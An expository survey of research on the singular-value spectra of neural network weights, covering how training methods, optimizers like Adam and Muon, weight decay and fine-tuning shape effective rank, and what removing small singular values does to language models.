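A trained network may have few large singular values because its task requires only a few, or because the training method produces such a spectrum whatever the task. Unless the training method can be ruled out as the cause, a low effective rank doesn't show how much the task requires. To separate the two influences, researchers change the data while keeping the method fixed, or the reverse, and they find that both kinds of change alter the spectrum.

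### How components grow in a deep linear network

The theory is most complete for deep linear networks. Extra layers change how such a network learns, but they do not let it compute anything new, because the product of its matrices is still one linear map. Saxe and colleagues worked out the learning process in 2014.

Take two matrices trained by gradient descent on squared error, with inputs that vary equally and independently in every direction. The best linear map for the data has its own singular values. Suppose the network starts with small weights whose singular vectors already match those of this map. Its components then learn independently. A component with strength $s$ in the data has one weight $a$ in the first matrix and one weight $b$ in the second, and it contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2$ to the loss. With very small steps, the weights change at the rates

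$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(s - ab).$$

If they start equal they stay equal, and their product $p = ab$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2p(s - p).$$

Growth is slow while $p$ is small, fastest at $p = s/2$, and slow again near $s$, so the curve is S-shaped. Starting from $p_0$, the component reaches half its final strength at time $\ln(s/p_0 - 1)/(2s)$, so a component that is twice as strong in the data takes roughly half as long. The table shows four components that all start at 0.001.

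| Strength in the data | $t = 1$ | $t = 2$ | $t = 4$ | $t = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.71 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Entropy effective rank | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

Before training, the four strengths are equal and the entropy effective rank is 4. It falls to 1.2 as the strongest component grows, then rises to 3.1, the value for the data. If training stops at $t = 2$, the spectrum is graded and has an effective rank of 1.8, although the network has hardly begun to learn two more components in the data.

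If a single matrix is trained on the same data, each component instead grows at the rate $s - p$. Starting from zero, all the components reach the same fraction of their final strength at the same time, so the effective rank is 3.1 from the first step. The data determine the final strengths, while the second layer makes the network learn the components one after another. With $L$ matrices, the rate becomes $L\,p^{2-2/L}(s - p)$, and each additional layer delays the weak components further.

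### Falling effective rank in larger networks

The derivation requires the output directions of one layer to match the input directions of the next. Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, checked this in an image classifier (VGG-16), an image generator, a speech recogniser and a transformer language model. The directions did not match at the start of training. A weak match between the strongest components appeared early and then became more diffuse.

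The largest singular values still grew disproportionately, as predicted, and the effective rank of nearly every matrix fell during training. Effective rank here was the entropy of the singular values, without the exponential, divided by the full rank, so it shows a trend but doesn't count components. Singular vectors with large singular values also settled into their final directions earlier than the rest. When Yunis and colleagues deleted the half of the components with the smallest singular values from every matrix except the final layer, the networks performed almost as well as before. But the layers were poorly aligned, so something other than the mechanism in linear networks may cause the trend.

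Some of the trend comes from the training settings. In the image classifier, the effective rank changed abruptly midway through training although the data stayed the same, probably because the learning rate dropped tenfold at that point. Weight decay had a larger effect. Yunis and colleagues trained each network with four strengths of decay, including none, and stronger decay lowered the effective rank in every network. Networks with very strong decay still performed well at much lower rank, unless the decay was so strong that all the singular values collapsed. The effective rank under ordinary settings was therefore higher than the task required.

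Other experiments show the influence of the data. Yunis and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 images with either true or random labels, using no weight decay and a constant learning rate. Both versions fitted every training label, but the middle layers had a much lower effective rank with true labels. The images and the method were the same, so the difference must come from the labels. This agrees with Staats and colleagues' finding that memorising shuffled labels takes up more of the spectrum.

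Grokking shows the influence of both the data and the training method in one task. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but starts to predict new ones correctly only much later, often suddenly. Yunis and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition, where sums wrap around like the hours on a clock.

| Share of examples used for training | Weight decay | Accuracy on new examples | Effective rank |
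|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | Stays poor | Stays high |
| 30% | Strong | Rises suddenly after a long delay | Drops at the same time |
| 70% | None | Rises gradually | Falls |
| 90% | None | Rises without a long delay | Low from early in training |

Adding weight decay lowers the effective rank when the network is trained on 30% of the examples, and adding examples lowers it even without weight decay. In each case the network generalizes when its effective rank falls, so a low rank here reflects something about the task. But strong decay leaves most singular values near zero, while the network trained on 90% of the examples has many above 1. Counting the singular values above a threshold such as 0.5 could therefore give very different totals for two networks that have both learned to add.

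Yunis and colleagues caution that they do not know how low rank relates to generalization, and that high-rank solutions might generalize as well. A low rank can also mean that a network has failed to learn something useful. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) discusses simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on simple aspects of the data even when more complex ones would be useful.

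### Why weight decay favours low-rank products

For a single matrix, the weight-decay penalty is the sum of the squared singular values. It shrinks them all by the same proportion and does not favour low rank. When two matrices act only through their product, however, weight decay on both amounts to penalising the sum of the product's singular values, known as the nuclear norm. Andriianov and colleagues trace this result to work by Srebro and colleagues in 2004.

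For one component, let $\sigma = ab$. Its penalty is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a^2 + b^2) = ab + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)^2,$$

which is smallest when $a = b$ and then equals $\sigma$. For matrices $A$ and $B$ with product $W$, dividing each component of $W$ evenly between the factors gives a total penalty of $\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_r$. No other factorization costs less, because for every component

$$\sigma_i = u_i^\top A B v_i \le \tfrac{1}{2}\|A^\top u_i\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|B v_i\|^2.$$

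The $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $v_i$. Summed over all components, the right-hand side therefore cannot exceed $\tfrac{1}{2}(\|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2)$.

A penalty on the plain sum of the singular values can remove weak components, as in the quadratic network of Defilippis and colleagues, because it shrinks small singular values as strongly as large ones. Suppose the singular values that best fit the data are 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, as in the earlier table, and the weight decay has strength 0.5. Training a single matrix gives 2.67, 1.33, 0.67 and 0.33, and the entropy effective rank stays at 3.1. Training a product of two matrices gives 3.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the effective rank falls to 2.4.

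Every attention head in a transformer contains two such products, query–key and value–output. As Andriianov and colleagues note, Kobayashi and colleagues showed in 2024 that weight decay can make both of them low-rank, so a concentrated spectrum in an attention head may come partly from weight decay. The equivalence is exact only when the decay is a term in the loss. Most language models train with AdamW, which rescales the gradient for each weight and applies the decay separately, so for them the argument implies a tendency toward low rank but doesn't give an exact formula.

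### Forcing the rank down

In October 2026, Andriianov and colleagues applied the nuclear norm directly to each weight matrix. Their spectral weight decay subtracts about the same small amount from every singular value after each training step. If that amount is 0.01, a singular value of 2 falls by 0.5% and one of 0.02 falls by 50%. Ordinary weight decay would shrink both by the same percentage.

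In a language model with 257 million parameters trained with Adam, the method cut the mean entropy effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the loss on new text by 1.10%, compared with training without the penalty. More than half of the components that this measure had counted were therefore unnecessary for nearly the same performance. Because the loss did rise, the discarded capacity may have contributed slightly to performance.

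This does not mean the ordinary model left half its components idle. Andriianov and colleagues also took a smaller model trained with ordinary weight decay and applied spectral decay during a short period of further training. At the same effective rank, this model had a much higher loss than one trained with spectral decay from the start, and it needed a far stronger penalty before its rank changed noticeably. The retraining may have been too brief for the model to reorganize, but the result suggests that a network can do a task with few components if training favours using few from the start, while an ordinarily trained network spreads the same work over more.

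Andriianov and colleagues trained small networks on 3,000 handwritten digits, 60% of them with randomly replaced labels. Spectral decay raised accuracy on correctly labelled test images by up to 17.8 percentage points over ordinary decay. In this setting, the training method lowered the rank, and the lower rank made the networks fit fewer of the wrong labels.

### The number of outputs

Whether learning adds a few outliers to a random bulk depends on the kind of task. In a network, both the activations and the gradients pass through the initial random weights, so the learned directions depend on those weights. The formulas of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi do not allow for this dependence. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) develops a theory for very wide networks that includes it and calculates when each outlier leaves the bulk during training.

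Their picture of a fixed bulk with a few outliers fits image classifiers trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The bulk stayed in place over thousands of training steps while a few outliers moved away from it, and networks with 256 channels behaved much like those with 2,048. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the bulk shifted towards smaller values and grew a tail of large values beyond the Marchenko–Pastur edge. The change was stronger in language models trained on 4 billion tokens, whose spectra did not fit the picture at any width from 192 to 1,536.

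Lauditi and colleagues suggest that the number of outputs explains the difference. In a deep linear network, each gradient step adds one rank-one term per output to a hidden matrix, so ten outputs can produce only a few strong directions. A language model has an output for every token in its vocabulary. In these experiments the vocabulary had about 50,000 tokens, and one of the models was only 768 dimensions wide. A language model's updates can therefore affect every direction of the matrix at once. In a simplified linear network with a similarly large number of outputs, the bulk generally no longer follows the Marchenko–Pastur law after even one training step.

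The explanation is tentative, because the simplified theory covers only one step and the language models differed from the image classifiers in much more than their outputs. But it gives a reason to expect outlier counts to work better for small classifiers than for language models, where the count by Dewage and colleagues had problems. The training method also matters in the theory, because changing a constant that scales the network's output makes the outliers larger or smaller on the same data.

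### Adam and Muon

The choice of optimizer provides a more direct test, since two optimizers can train the same network on the same data. Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. Muon, a newer optimizer, treats a weight matrix as a whole. It takes a running average of the gradients, computes the matrix

$$M = U \Sigma V^\top,$$

and uses $UV^\top$ as the update. Singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 in the averaged gradient all become 1, so Muon changes the weights equally strongly in every direction that the gradient contains.

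Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared Muon and Adam on a language model with 160 million parameters, using ten random starts, in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. Muon gave more even spectra than Adam throughout training by all four measures, including an entropy effective rank computed from squared singular values. Adam's spectra varied a lot between starts.

Their explanation links the spectrum to how often facts appear in the data. Suppose a matrix stores each fact as a rank-one component that maps a subject to the right answer, and the vectors for different facts are perpendicular. Each fact's strength in the gradient then follows its frequency. Plain gradient descent strengthens common facts first, whereas Muon strengthens all of them at about the same rate. If the $k$-th most common of 1,000 facts has a frequency proportional to $1/k$, one step from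 zero weights gives a stable rank of about 1.6 with gradient descent and about 1,000 with Muon, even though the number of facts is the same.

An experiment with invented biographies of more than 200,000 people supports this account. Models trained with Adam and with Muon both learned facts about the people who appeared often, but the Muon models did much better on those who appeared rarely. The additional strong components under Muon therefore probably held useful knowledge.

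Goyal and Ramkumar (2026), in *Spectrally Targeted Muon*, altered Muon to find out which parts of the update mattered. They trained a 12-layer language model on 0.8 billion tokens and equalized either the larger or the smaller singular values of each update, leaving the rest unchanged.

| Training method | Final loss on new text |
|---|---|
| Muon, all singular values equalized | 3.280 |
| All but the few largest equalized | 3.309 |
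| AdamW with a gradual start | 3.396 |
| Only the largest equalized, best version | 3.425 |

The version that equalized all but the largest singular values came close to Muon, although the values it equalized made up at most 13% of the averaged gradient's sum of squares. The small singular values in the updates were therefore not just noise. AdamW greatly lowered the effective rank of the weights, while Muon did not. Equalizing only the largest values lowered it most. Here a low effective rank went with worse predictions, so it cannot have meant that the network had found everything the task required.

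Other comparisons mostly agree. Andriianov and colleagues found higher effective ranks with Muon and SOAP, another optimizer that works on whole matrices, than with the other optimizers they tried at the same weight decay. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports a higher stable rank and entropy under Muon in query, key and value matrices. *How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) reports the same for most layers of three networks that process 3D shapes. *Muon$^p$* (2026) describes a variant of Muon whose updates keep more of the difference between strong and weak directions. Effective rank falls much faster under this variant than under Muon.

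Some concentration remains under Muon. In *NuMuon*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 16.8 billion tokens and measured stable rank as a share of full rank. Under AdamW, this share dropped sharply at the start. Under Muon, it stayed high for a few hundred steps, then settled somewhat higher than AdamW's but still low. They also found low shares in Moonlight and Kimi-K2, two large published models trained with Muon, and concluded that low-rank structure emerges under either optimizer.

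A square matrix of independent random numbers has a stable rank of only a quarter of its full rank, because its largest singular value is twice the root-mean-square of its singular values. The baseline for such shares in a square matrix is therefore 25%, not 100%, and a low share shows learned concentration only to the extent that it is below that. Stable rank also depends heavily on the largest singular value, so these results are compatible with the more even spectra that Wang and colleagues found by other measures.

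Dolatabadi and colleagues then limited each Muon update to its strongest directions. In models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, this lowered the stable rank of the weights further, with similar progress in training. Goyal and Ramkumar had found that neglecting the weak directions did harm. The two results are hard to compare directly, because Goyal and Ramkumar's method left the weak directions in the update at their original, tiny scale and differed in other settings. Both results show that changing only the updates can change the effective rank of the trained weights.

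An optimizer's effect on the spectrum may depend on the data. *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio, 2026), a paper written almost entirely by an AI system, compares small transformers trained on Shakespeare and on CIFAR-10. AdamW made the stable rank collapse on the text but not on the images, while Muon preserved it on both. Muon produced the better language model, but AdamW produced the better image classifier. The experiments were small, with three runs each, and the tasks differed in more than the type of data, but the results suggest that one can't correct a measured rank by subtracting a fixed "Adam effect".

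### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data, so the weights before and after can be compared directly. Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Diffract* for OLMo 2 language models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They continued training on mathematics, instructions, computer code or general text, typically for 10 to 20 billion tokens.

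Fine-tuning hardly changed the singular values. When Borodin and colleagues replaced the singular values of the fine-tuned matrices with the original ones, the models performed just as well. What the models had learned was in the singular vectors, which fine-tuning had rotated. Every measure of effective rank in the first section uses only the singular values, so none of them would have shown that a model had become better at mathematics.

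The vectors that turned most belonged to narrow peaks in the spectrum, where many singular values lie close together. Borodin and colleagues think these peaks help a model to adapt. A simpler possible explanation is that a small change to a matrix can turn its singular vectors a long way when their singular values are nearly equal. For example, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of a diagonal matrix with singular values 1 and 0.99 changes those values to about 1.006 and 0.984, but turns the singular vectors by 32 degrees. If the original values are 1 and 0.5, the same change turns the vectors by only about 1 degree. Some of the turning in the peaks may therefore be a mixing of neighbouring vectors that has little effect on what the matrix does.

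Longer initial training changed the spectra far more than fine-tuning did. In 1-billion-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens, the attention heads had spectra close to a power law. After 100 billion tokens or more, these spectra had developed outliers and several peaks, which neither a power law nor the Marchenko–Pastur law describes. The MLP matrices stayed closer to a power law, though the fit worsened with more training. A longer run uses more data and more training steps, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

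One can also decompose the change, $\Delta W$, which is the fine-tuned matrix minus the original. Borodin and colleagues removed the weakest components of this difference and tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They could remove 70% of the singular values in the 13-billion-parameter model and 50% in the 7-billion-parameter model without a clear loss of accuracy. In two of the 1-billion-parameter models, removing 30% reduced accuracy by about a tenth. The updates therefore used many components, especially in small models. Size may not be the only reason, because the largest model had more initial training and less fine-tuning.

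All of these models were trained with AdamW, and all their weights were free to change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters, keeps the original matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. The user chooses the rank of this product in advance, so the update's low rank is not evidence of what the new task requires.

The restriction can also create new dominant directions. In a 4,096×4,096 matrix whose entries behave like random numbers with standard deviation 0.02, the edge of the spectrum is at 2.56, and a new component needs a strength of at least 1.28 to produce an outlier. An update with a Frobenius norm of 8, about a tenth of the matrix's own, moves the edge only to 2.57 if it resembles random noise spread over all the directions. If an update with the same norm consists of eight equal components in directions unrelated to the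 matrix, each has a strength of 2.83 and produces an outlier at about 3.41. The two updates differ only in how they are arranged, but the first produces no outliers and the second produces eight. A real trained matrix already has outliers, so the new components would rank near the top only if they also exceeded those.

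## What happens when small singular values are removed from language models

The training method affects how many small singular values a network has, but researchers can't tell from the spectrum alone whether the network uses them. They can check by setting chosen singular values to zero, rebuilding the matrix and running the altered network. If its predictions stay the same, the network did not need those components, at least while everything else was intact.

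Experiments on language models usually measure the damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to a uniform guess among five tokens. Some experiments instead measure accuracy on a set of questions, and one measure can improve while the other worsens.

The size of a singular value is not enough to predict how removing it will affect the loss, because the layer's inputs may vary strongly along the corresponding direction even when the value is small. The effect also depends on how later layers use the changed output, so one has to measure it experimentally.

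### LASER

*The Truth Is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) found that discarding most of a weight matrix's components can make a language model answer some questions better, with no further training. The method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), keeps only the components of a single matrix that have the largest singular values. For each model and task, Sharma and colleagues used 20% of the questions to search for the best layer, matrix type and fraction of the rank to keep, and reported the accuracy on the other 80%.

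They looked closely at GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on CounterFact, a set of factual prompts about things like a person's mother tongue. In the attention layers, they could drastically reduce a matrix's rank with little effect. Reducing the rank of MLP matrices made the answers worse in early layers but improved them from about layer 20 onwards, especially when the cut was to the up-projection. The best single cut raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%, and combining cuts in several layers raised it to 29.2%. Some of the cuts removed about 99% of a matrix's rank.

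The table gives accuracy before and after the best single cut for three models, in percent.

| Test | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 17.3 → 19.3 | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 |
| HotPotQA (open questions) | 6.1 → 6.7 | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | 50.0 → 52.3 | 50.2 → 56.2 | 59.3 → 64.5 |
| Gender from a biography | 87.5 → 93.7 | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 |
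| Profession from a biography | 64.5 → 72.5 | 75.6 → 82.1 | 85.0 → 86.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 56.2 → 56.2 | 54.9 → 55.6 | 50.5 → 56.2 |
| Epistemic reasoning | 37.1 → 41.8 | 37.1 → 38.3 | 44.8 → 63.4 |
| Wikidata questions | 28.0 → 30.7 | 51.8 → 65.9 | 59.5 → 62.0 |

Some of these gains are hard to interpret. The test of epistemic reasoning has two possible answers, and RoBERTa and GPT-J both scored 37.1% on it before any cut. Because the models are so different, the matching scores very likely mean that each gave the same answer to almost every question. A model that always gave the other answer would score 62.9%, close to the 63.4% that Llama 2 reached after its cut. On TruthfulQA, three of the six scores are 56.2%. In these cases the cut may only have changed which answer the model gave most often. The loss also rose in some cases where accuracy improved. For example, GPT-J's accuracy on gender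 rose from 70.9% to 97.5% while its loss rose from 3.86 to 4.20.

CounterFact is better evidence, because the model has to produce the answer. Sharma and colleagues looked at the questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after they removed the small singular values. The full model had mostly answered these with common words such as "the" and "of". When they kept only the components with small singular values, the model gave either common words or a wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong language. They suggest that the components favour conflicting answers, and that the model outputs a common word when all of them act together.

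But this doesn't make the weak components noise. Common words are often the right prediction in ordinary text, and the cut to the up-projection raised GPT-J's perplexity from 4.8 to 5.0 on held-out text from the collection it was trained on. The discarded components had apparently made the model slightly better at the task it was trained for and worse at a different one.

The improved answers mostly concerned facts that appear rarely in GPT-J's training data. This counts against the simplest reading of Wang and colleagues' account, in which a fact's strength in the gradient follows its frequency. If rare facts were stored in the weak components of these late matrices, removing those components should have erased them. Perhaps the model stores the rare facts in other layers, and the late layer's weak components only interfere with recalling them.

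According to *Small Singular Values Matter*, Hsu and colleagues had earlier found small singular values to be critical for performance when they fine-tuned their models before removing components. They published this work in *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* (2022).

### Removing a tenth of the spectrum at a time

*Small Singular Values Matter* examines this disagreement. It is by the three physicists who had earlier filtered small singular values out of image classifiers. They ranked the singular values of each matrix and divided them into ten equal groups. Then they removed one group from every matrix of one type, such as all the query matrices, and measured the rise in perplexity on text from books. The model was a Pythia with 410 million parameters, which they did not fine-tune.

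Removing the largest tenth of the singular values consistently caused a large rise in perplexity. In the query, key and value matrices, removing smaller values did less damage, though they still contributed. The attention-output matrices, whose spectra had stayed close to those of random matrices, were less sensitive overall. In the up- and down-projections, however, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle.

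The sizes of the singular values suggest that removing the smallest ones should matter less than removing ones from the middle. In a random 4,096×1,024 matrix, the smallest tenth of the singular values holds about 3% of the sum of squares, and a tenth from the middle holds about 9%. If the inputs varied equally in every direction, the squared change in the output would be nearly three times as large after removing the middle tenth as after removing the smallest. For the smallest tenth to matter more, the inputs must vary more along its directions, or later layers must respond more strongly to its output.

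The physicists had a reason to look at the small end. In the MLP matrices of Pythia, some singular values lay below the lower edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law as well as above the upper one. To find out whether these components had anything to do with the data, they compared each input direction $v_k$ with the eigenvectors $f_j$ of the activation covariance, which are the perpendicular directions that describe how the layer's inputs vary. The overlap is the best match:

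$$O_k = \max_j\; v_k \cdot f_j.$$

An overlap of 1 means the two directions coincide. In BERT, an older Google language model whose token vectors have 768 entries, unrelated directions would give a best match of about 0.12. The overlap in one up-projection exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in between. Pythia's up- and down-projections had the same pattern in one of the layers examined, as did the up-projection and gate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The attention-output matrices in these layers had no singular values far outside the random range and no notable overlap.

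The overlap at the small end also appears late in training. After 1,000 steps, the strongest components of every type of matrix in one Pythia layer already matched directions in the activations. The weakest components of the down-projection did so only towards the end of the 143,000 training steps. This is evidence that training shaped both ends of the spectrum, and a count of large outliers would miss the small end.

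However, the overlap does not show that the small components handle important directions. The formula takes the best match among all the eigenvectors, so a component that matches a direction along which the inputs barely vary would score as high as one that matches the main direction of variation. In May 2025 the physicists wrote in the data record for *Small Singular Values Matter* that important directions "could be encoded" in small singular values. The final abstract omits "could". The removal experiment supports this stronger wording better than the overlap does, because the experiment measures an effect on the model's predictions.

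### How a small singular value can carry information

The physicists' explanation depends on the shape of the matrix. A random square matrix already has many singular values close to zero, so training can't distinguish a direction by making its singular value small. A non-square matrix starts with none near zero. For example, in a 4,096×1,024 matrix whose initial entries have standard deviation 0.02, the smallest singular value is about 0.64. A value of 0.3 after training would mean that the layer has learned to scale down that direction relative to the others.

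Results from the models partly support this. Pythia's query, key and value matrices are square, and their outliers lie only at the large end. Llama's key and value matrices are not square, and some of their singular values fall below the random range, with raised overlap in the activations. Llama's down-projection isn't square either, but it has no such values. The physicists suspect that the gate makes some of its weights redundant.

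The harm done by removing a small singular value suggests that later layers still use what remains of the signal along that direction. If the network worked best with the direction ignored, setting the singular value to zero should be harmless or even helpful. Suppose the inputs have a standard deviation of 4 along a direction with singular value 0.3, and 0.5 along a direction with a middling singular value of 1.2. The weak component then contributes $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$ to the output and the middling one $1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. Without training, the first direction would have contributed at least $0.64 \times 4 \approx 2.6$. Training has more than halved this strong signal, but deleting what remains still changes the output twice as much as deleting the middling component.

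The final version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, adds a linear random-matrix model to explain how singular vectors with small singular values can carry more information than those with larger ones.

### Removal before and after fine-tuning

In the preprint, the physicists suggested that small singular values matter mainly after fine-tuning, which would reconcile the findings of Sharma and colleagues with those of Hsu and colleagues. They tested this on BERT with BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They removed one tenth of the singular values from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning the model on the questions.

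Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning kept accuracy within the variation between five runs, but removing them after fine-tuning lowered it sharply. Removing the largest tenth lowered accuracy a lot in either order, and to nearly random guessing when done after fine-tuning.

The preprint took this to mean that the small components become important only through fine-tuning. But fine-tuning after a removal can also repair the damage, because the deleted singular values can grow back and the other weights can adapt. A model cut after fine-tuning gets no further training to repair it. The results could therefore look the same even if the small components had mattered just as much before fine-tuning. The physicists' own experiment on Pythia supports this explanation, because removing the smallest tenth of its MLP components raised perplexity without any fine-tuning.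 A fairer comparison would give both models the same amount of training after the cut.

Another difference, which the reconciliation omits, is that Sharma and colleagues searched for the one cut that helped most on each task. Many of the cuts they tried in early layers did harm. Their result shows that some removals improve some answers, which is consistent with a finding that removing small singular values throughout a model usually hurts performance.

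The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* claims less about fine-tuning than the preprint did. Its abstract still includes the overlap at both ends of the spectrum and the finding that removing singular values outside the random range raises perplexity far more than removing values from the bulk. It states that after fine-tuning, the smallest tenth "can be the third most influential part of the spectrum", but omits the preprint's claim that fine-tuning works primarily through the small singular values. It also omits the preprint's warning that removing small values from an aligned model, one trained to behave as its developers intend, could undo its alignment. The preprint had not tested this, since learning to answer BoolQ questions is not alignment training.

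The effect of removing small singular values may also depend on how long the model was fine-tuned. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a small personal project on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, found that the smallest singular values were critical early in fine-tuning but less so after longer training. The evidence is thin, but if the weakest components were a lasting store of task knowledge, we would expect them to stay important.

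### Compression with and without activation data

Engineers who compress a model by SVD have to remove much more than a tenth of each matrix's singular values. To save 20% of the space by storing a 4,096×4,096 matrix as two factors, they must reduce its rank to 1,638, which discards 60% of the singular values. For a 4,096×1,024 matrix, the same saving requires a rank of 655, which discards 36%. Plain truncation removes the smallest singular values first, including those that mattered in Pythia's MLP matrices.

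In the example above, compression methods that weight the matrix by its activation covariance would keep the component with singular value 0.3 and discard the one with 1.2. The effect of the inputs may also explain why Xu's spectral formulas poorly predicted how much accuracy would be lost to plain truncation.

Weighting helps most when the activations are closer to low rank than the weights, because the weighted matrix can't have a higher rank than the activation covariance. Yu and Wu reported this pattern in their 2023 paper *Compressing transformers: Features are low-rank, but weights are not!* The vision transformers that Garg and colleagues tested also fit the pattern, since they used less of their rank on real images than their singular values suggested.

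Activations described as "low rank" have no clean cut-off either. Liu, Paquette and Sous, in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, found that the spectra of a transformer's activations decline as power laws with exponents below 1. How concentrated the variance is depends on whether the exponent describes the variances or the standard deviations. With 1,024 directions and an exponent of 0.9, about 600 directions hold 90% of the total variance if the variances follow the power law, and about 10 do if the standard deviations follow it. Weighting by the activations can thus reduce the number of components a compressed model needs, but one still has to choose how much error to accept.

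The best number of components to remove also varies from matrix to matrix. In *From Low Rank Gradient Subspace Stabilization to Low-Rank Weights*, Jaiswal, Wang and colleagues describe the low-rank structure of language models as non-uniform across their weight matrices. That agrees with the removal experiments, in which removing components from Pythia's attention-output matrices did less damage than removing them from its other matrices. A single threshold for every matrix would remove too many components from some and too few from others.

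### Redundancy and damage

A network may be using a component even if removing it does no harm. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to the token's vector, so several layers can contribute to the same answer. Suppose the network answers correctly whenever the total contribution to the right answer exceeds 0.8, and two components in different layers each contribute 1. The intact network uses both components but needs only one, so deleting either leaves the answer unchanged. A researcher who tests them one at a time would therefore classify both as unused, even though deleting both makes the answer wrong.

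In the LASER experiments, removing over 90% of the components from one attention matrix in GPT-J did little harm when every other matrix was left intact. This doesn't show that 90% of the components in all the matrices are unnecessary, and the results of separate removals can't be added up to count the model's effective parameters. Sharma and colleagues note that when other researchers removed the same number of components from every matrix, performance eventually declined as more were removed. Measuring the loss can also reveal effects that accuracy misses, because the loss may rise even when the top answer stays the same.

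A drop in accuracy after removal doesn't prove that the removed components were learned, either. An appendix to the preprint of *Small Singular Values Matter* describes an experiment in which the physicists trained two small image classifiers of the same design. They froze the first two layers of one at their random starting values, so those layers learned nothing. That network reached 46% accuracy, against 53.5% for the fully trained one. They then deleted components holding 80% of the sum of the singular values from the first two layers of each network. The fully trained network's accuracy fell only to 50%, while the other's fell to the level of random guessing.

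The network depended on its frozen layers even though they contained only random numbers. Its later layers had learned to use the random layers' outputs, and deleting most of the components destroyed that signal. By contrast, training the first two layers had concentrated what mattered in fewer components. Removing components can therefore do more damage in layers that have learned less.

*SMoA* (2026), which proposes fine-tuning models by adjusting the spectrum of their weights, overlooks this. It cites the rise in perplexity after removal as proof that the small components of pretrained transformers cannot be pure noise. But the frozen layers were pure noise, and removing their components did far more damage. The overlap with the activations is better evidence that training shaped the small components of the MLP matrices, because we would not expect a frozen random layer to line up with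 its inputs.

Pythia's attention-output matrices have nearly random spectra, yet removing singular values from them did less damage than removing them from Pythia's other matrices. Neither a random-looking spectrum nor a small singular value reliably predicts how much a removal will harm the model.

Removing a component measures how much the rest of the network, as it stands, relies on it, not how many quantities training had to set. A network may rely on a random matrix that was never trained, and it may contain learned components whose removal would not change its answers. Retraining after the removal tests whether the network could learn to work without the component. Comparing any of these results with the true number of learned components requires a network for which that number is known.

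## Tests on networks whose function can be worked out

Researchers know what a few small networks compute and can work out how many components or parameters the computation takes. They can then check the spectrum and the measured learning coefficient against that count.

### Linear networks of known rank

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained linear networks with 100 inputs and 100 outputs. Each was the product of a $100 \times r$ matrix and an $r \times 100$ matrix, and the data came from a map that such a network can copy exactly. Lakkapragada estimated the learning coefficient by sampling at 20 values of $r$ between 1 and 100. A quadratic curve fitted the estimates very well, with the terms

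$$-0.429r^2 + 87.342r.$$

A matrix of this size and rank has $r(200 - r)$ free parameters. In theory, the learning coefficient is half of that, $-0.5r^2 + 100r$. The table lists twice the fitted terms, to give effective parameters.

| Rank | Count from the spectrum, and in theory | Count from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,900 | 1,661 |
| 50 | 7,500 | 6,589 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 8,888 |

The fitted curve has the right shape but is 11–13% too low. This comparison doesn't test the spectrum against the learning coefficient, because the two counts differ only when the network's inner dimension is larger than the rank of the product. With an inner dimension of 100, Aoyagi and Watanabe's formula would give 7,975 effective parameters for a product of rank 10, instead of 1,900.

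Other experiments did include spare dimensions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) tested the sampling method on randomly generated deep linear networks, reducing the rank of about half the matrices by a random amount. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports accurate estimates for such networks with up to 100 million parameters. The theoretical value is the lowest coefficient among all the best solutions, so the coefficient at a particular solution could be higher. *From Global to Local* (2025) proves that the standard convergence guarantees for this kind of sampling don't apply to deep linear networks. The method works on these networks in practice, but nobody has a general proof that it should.

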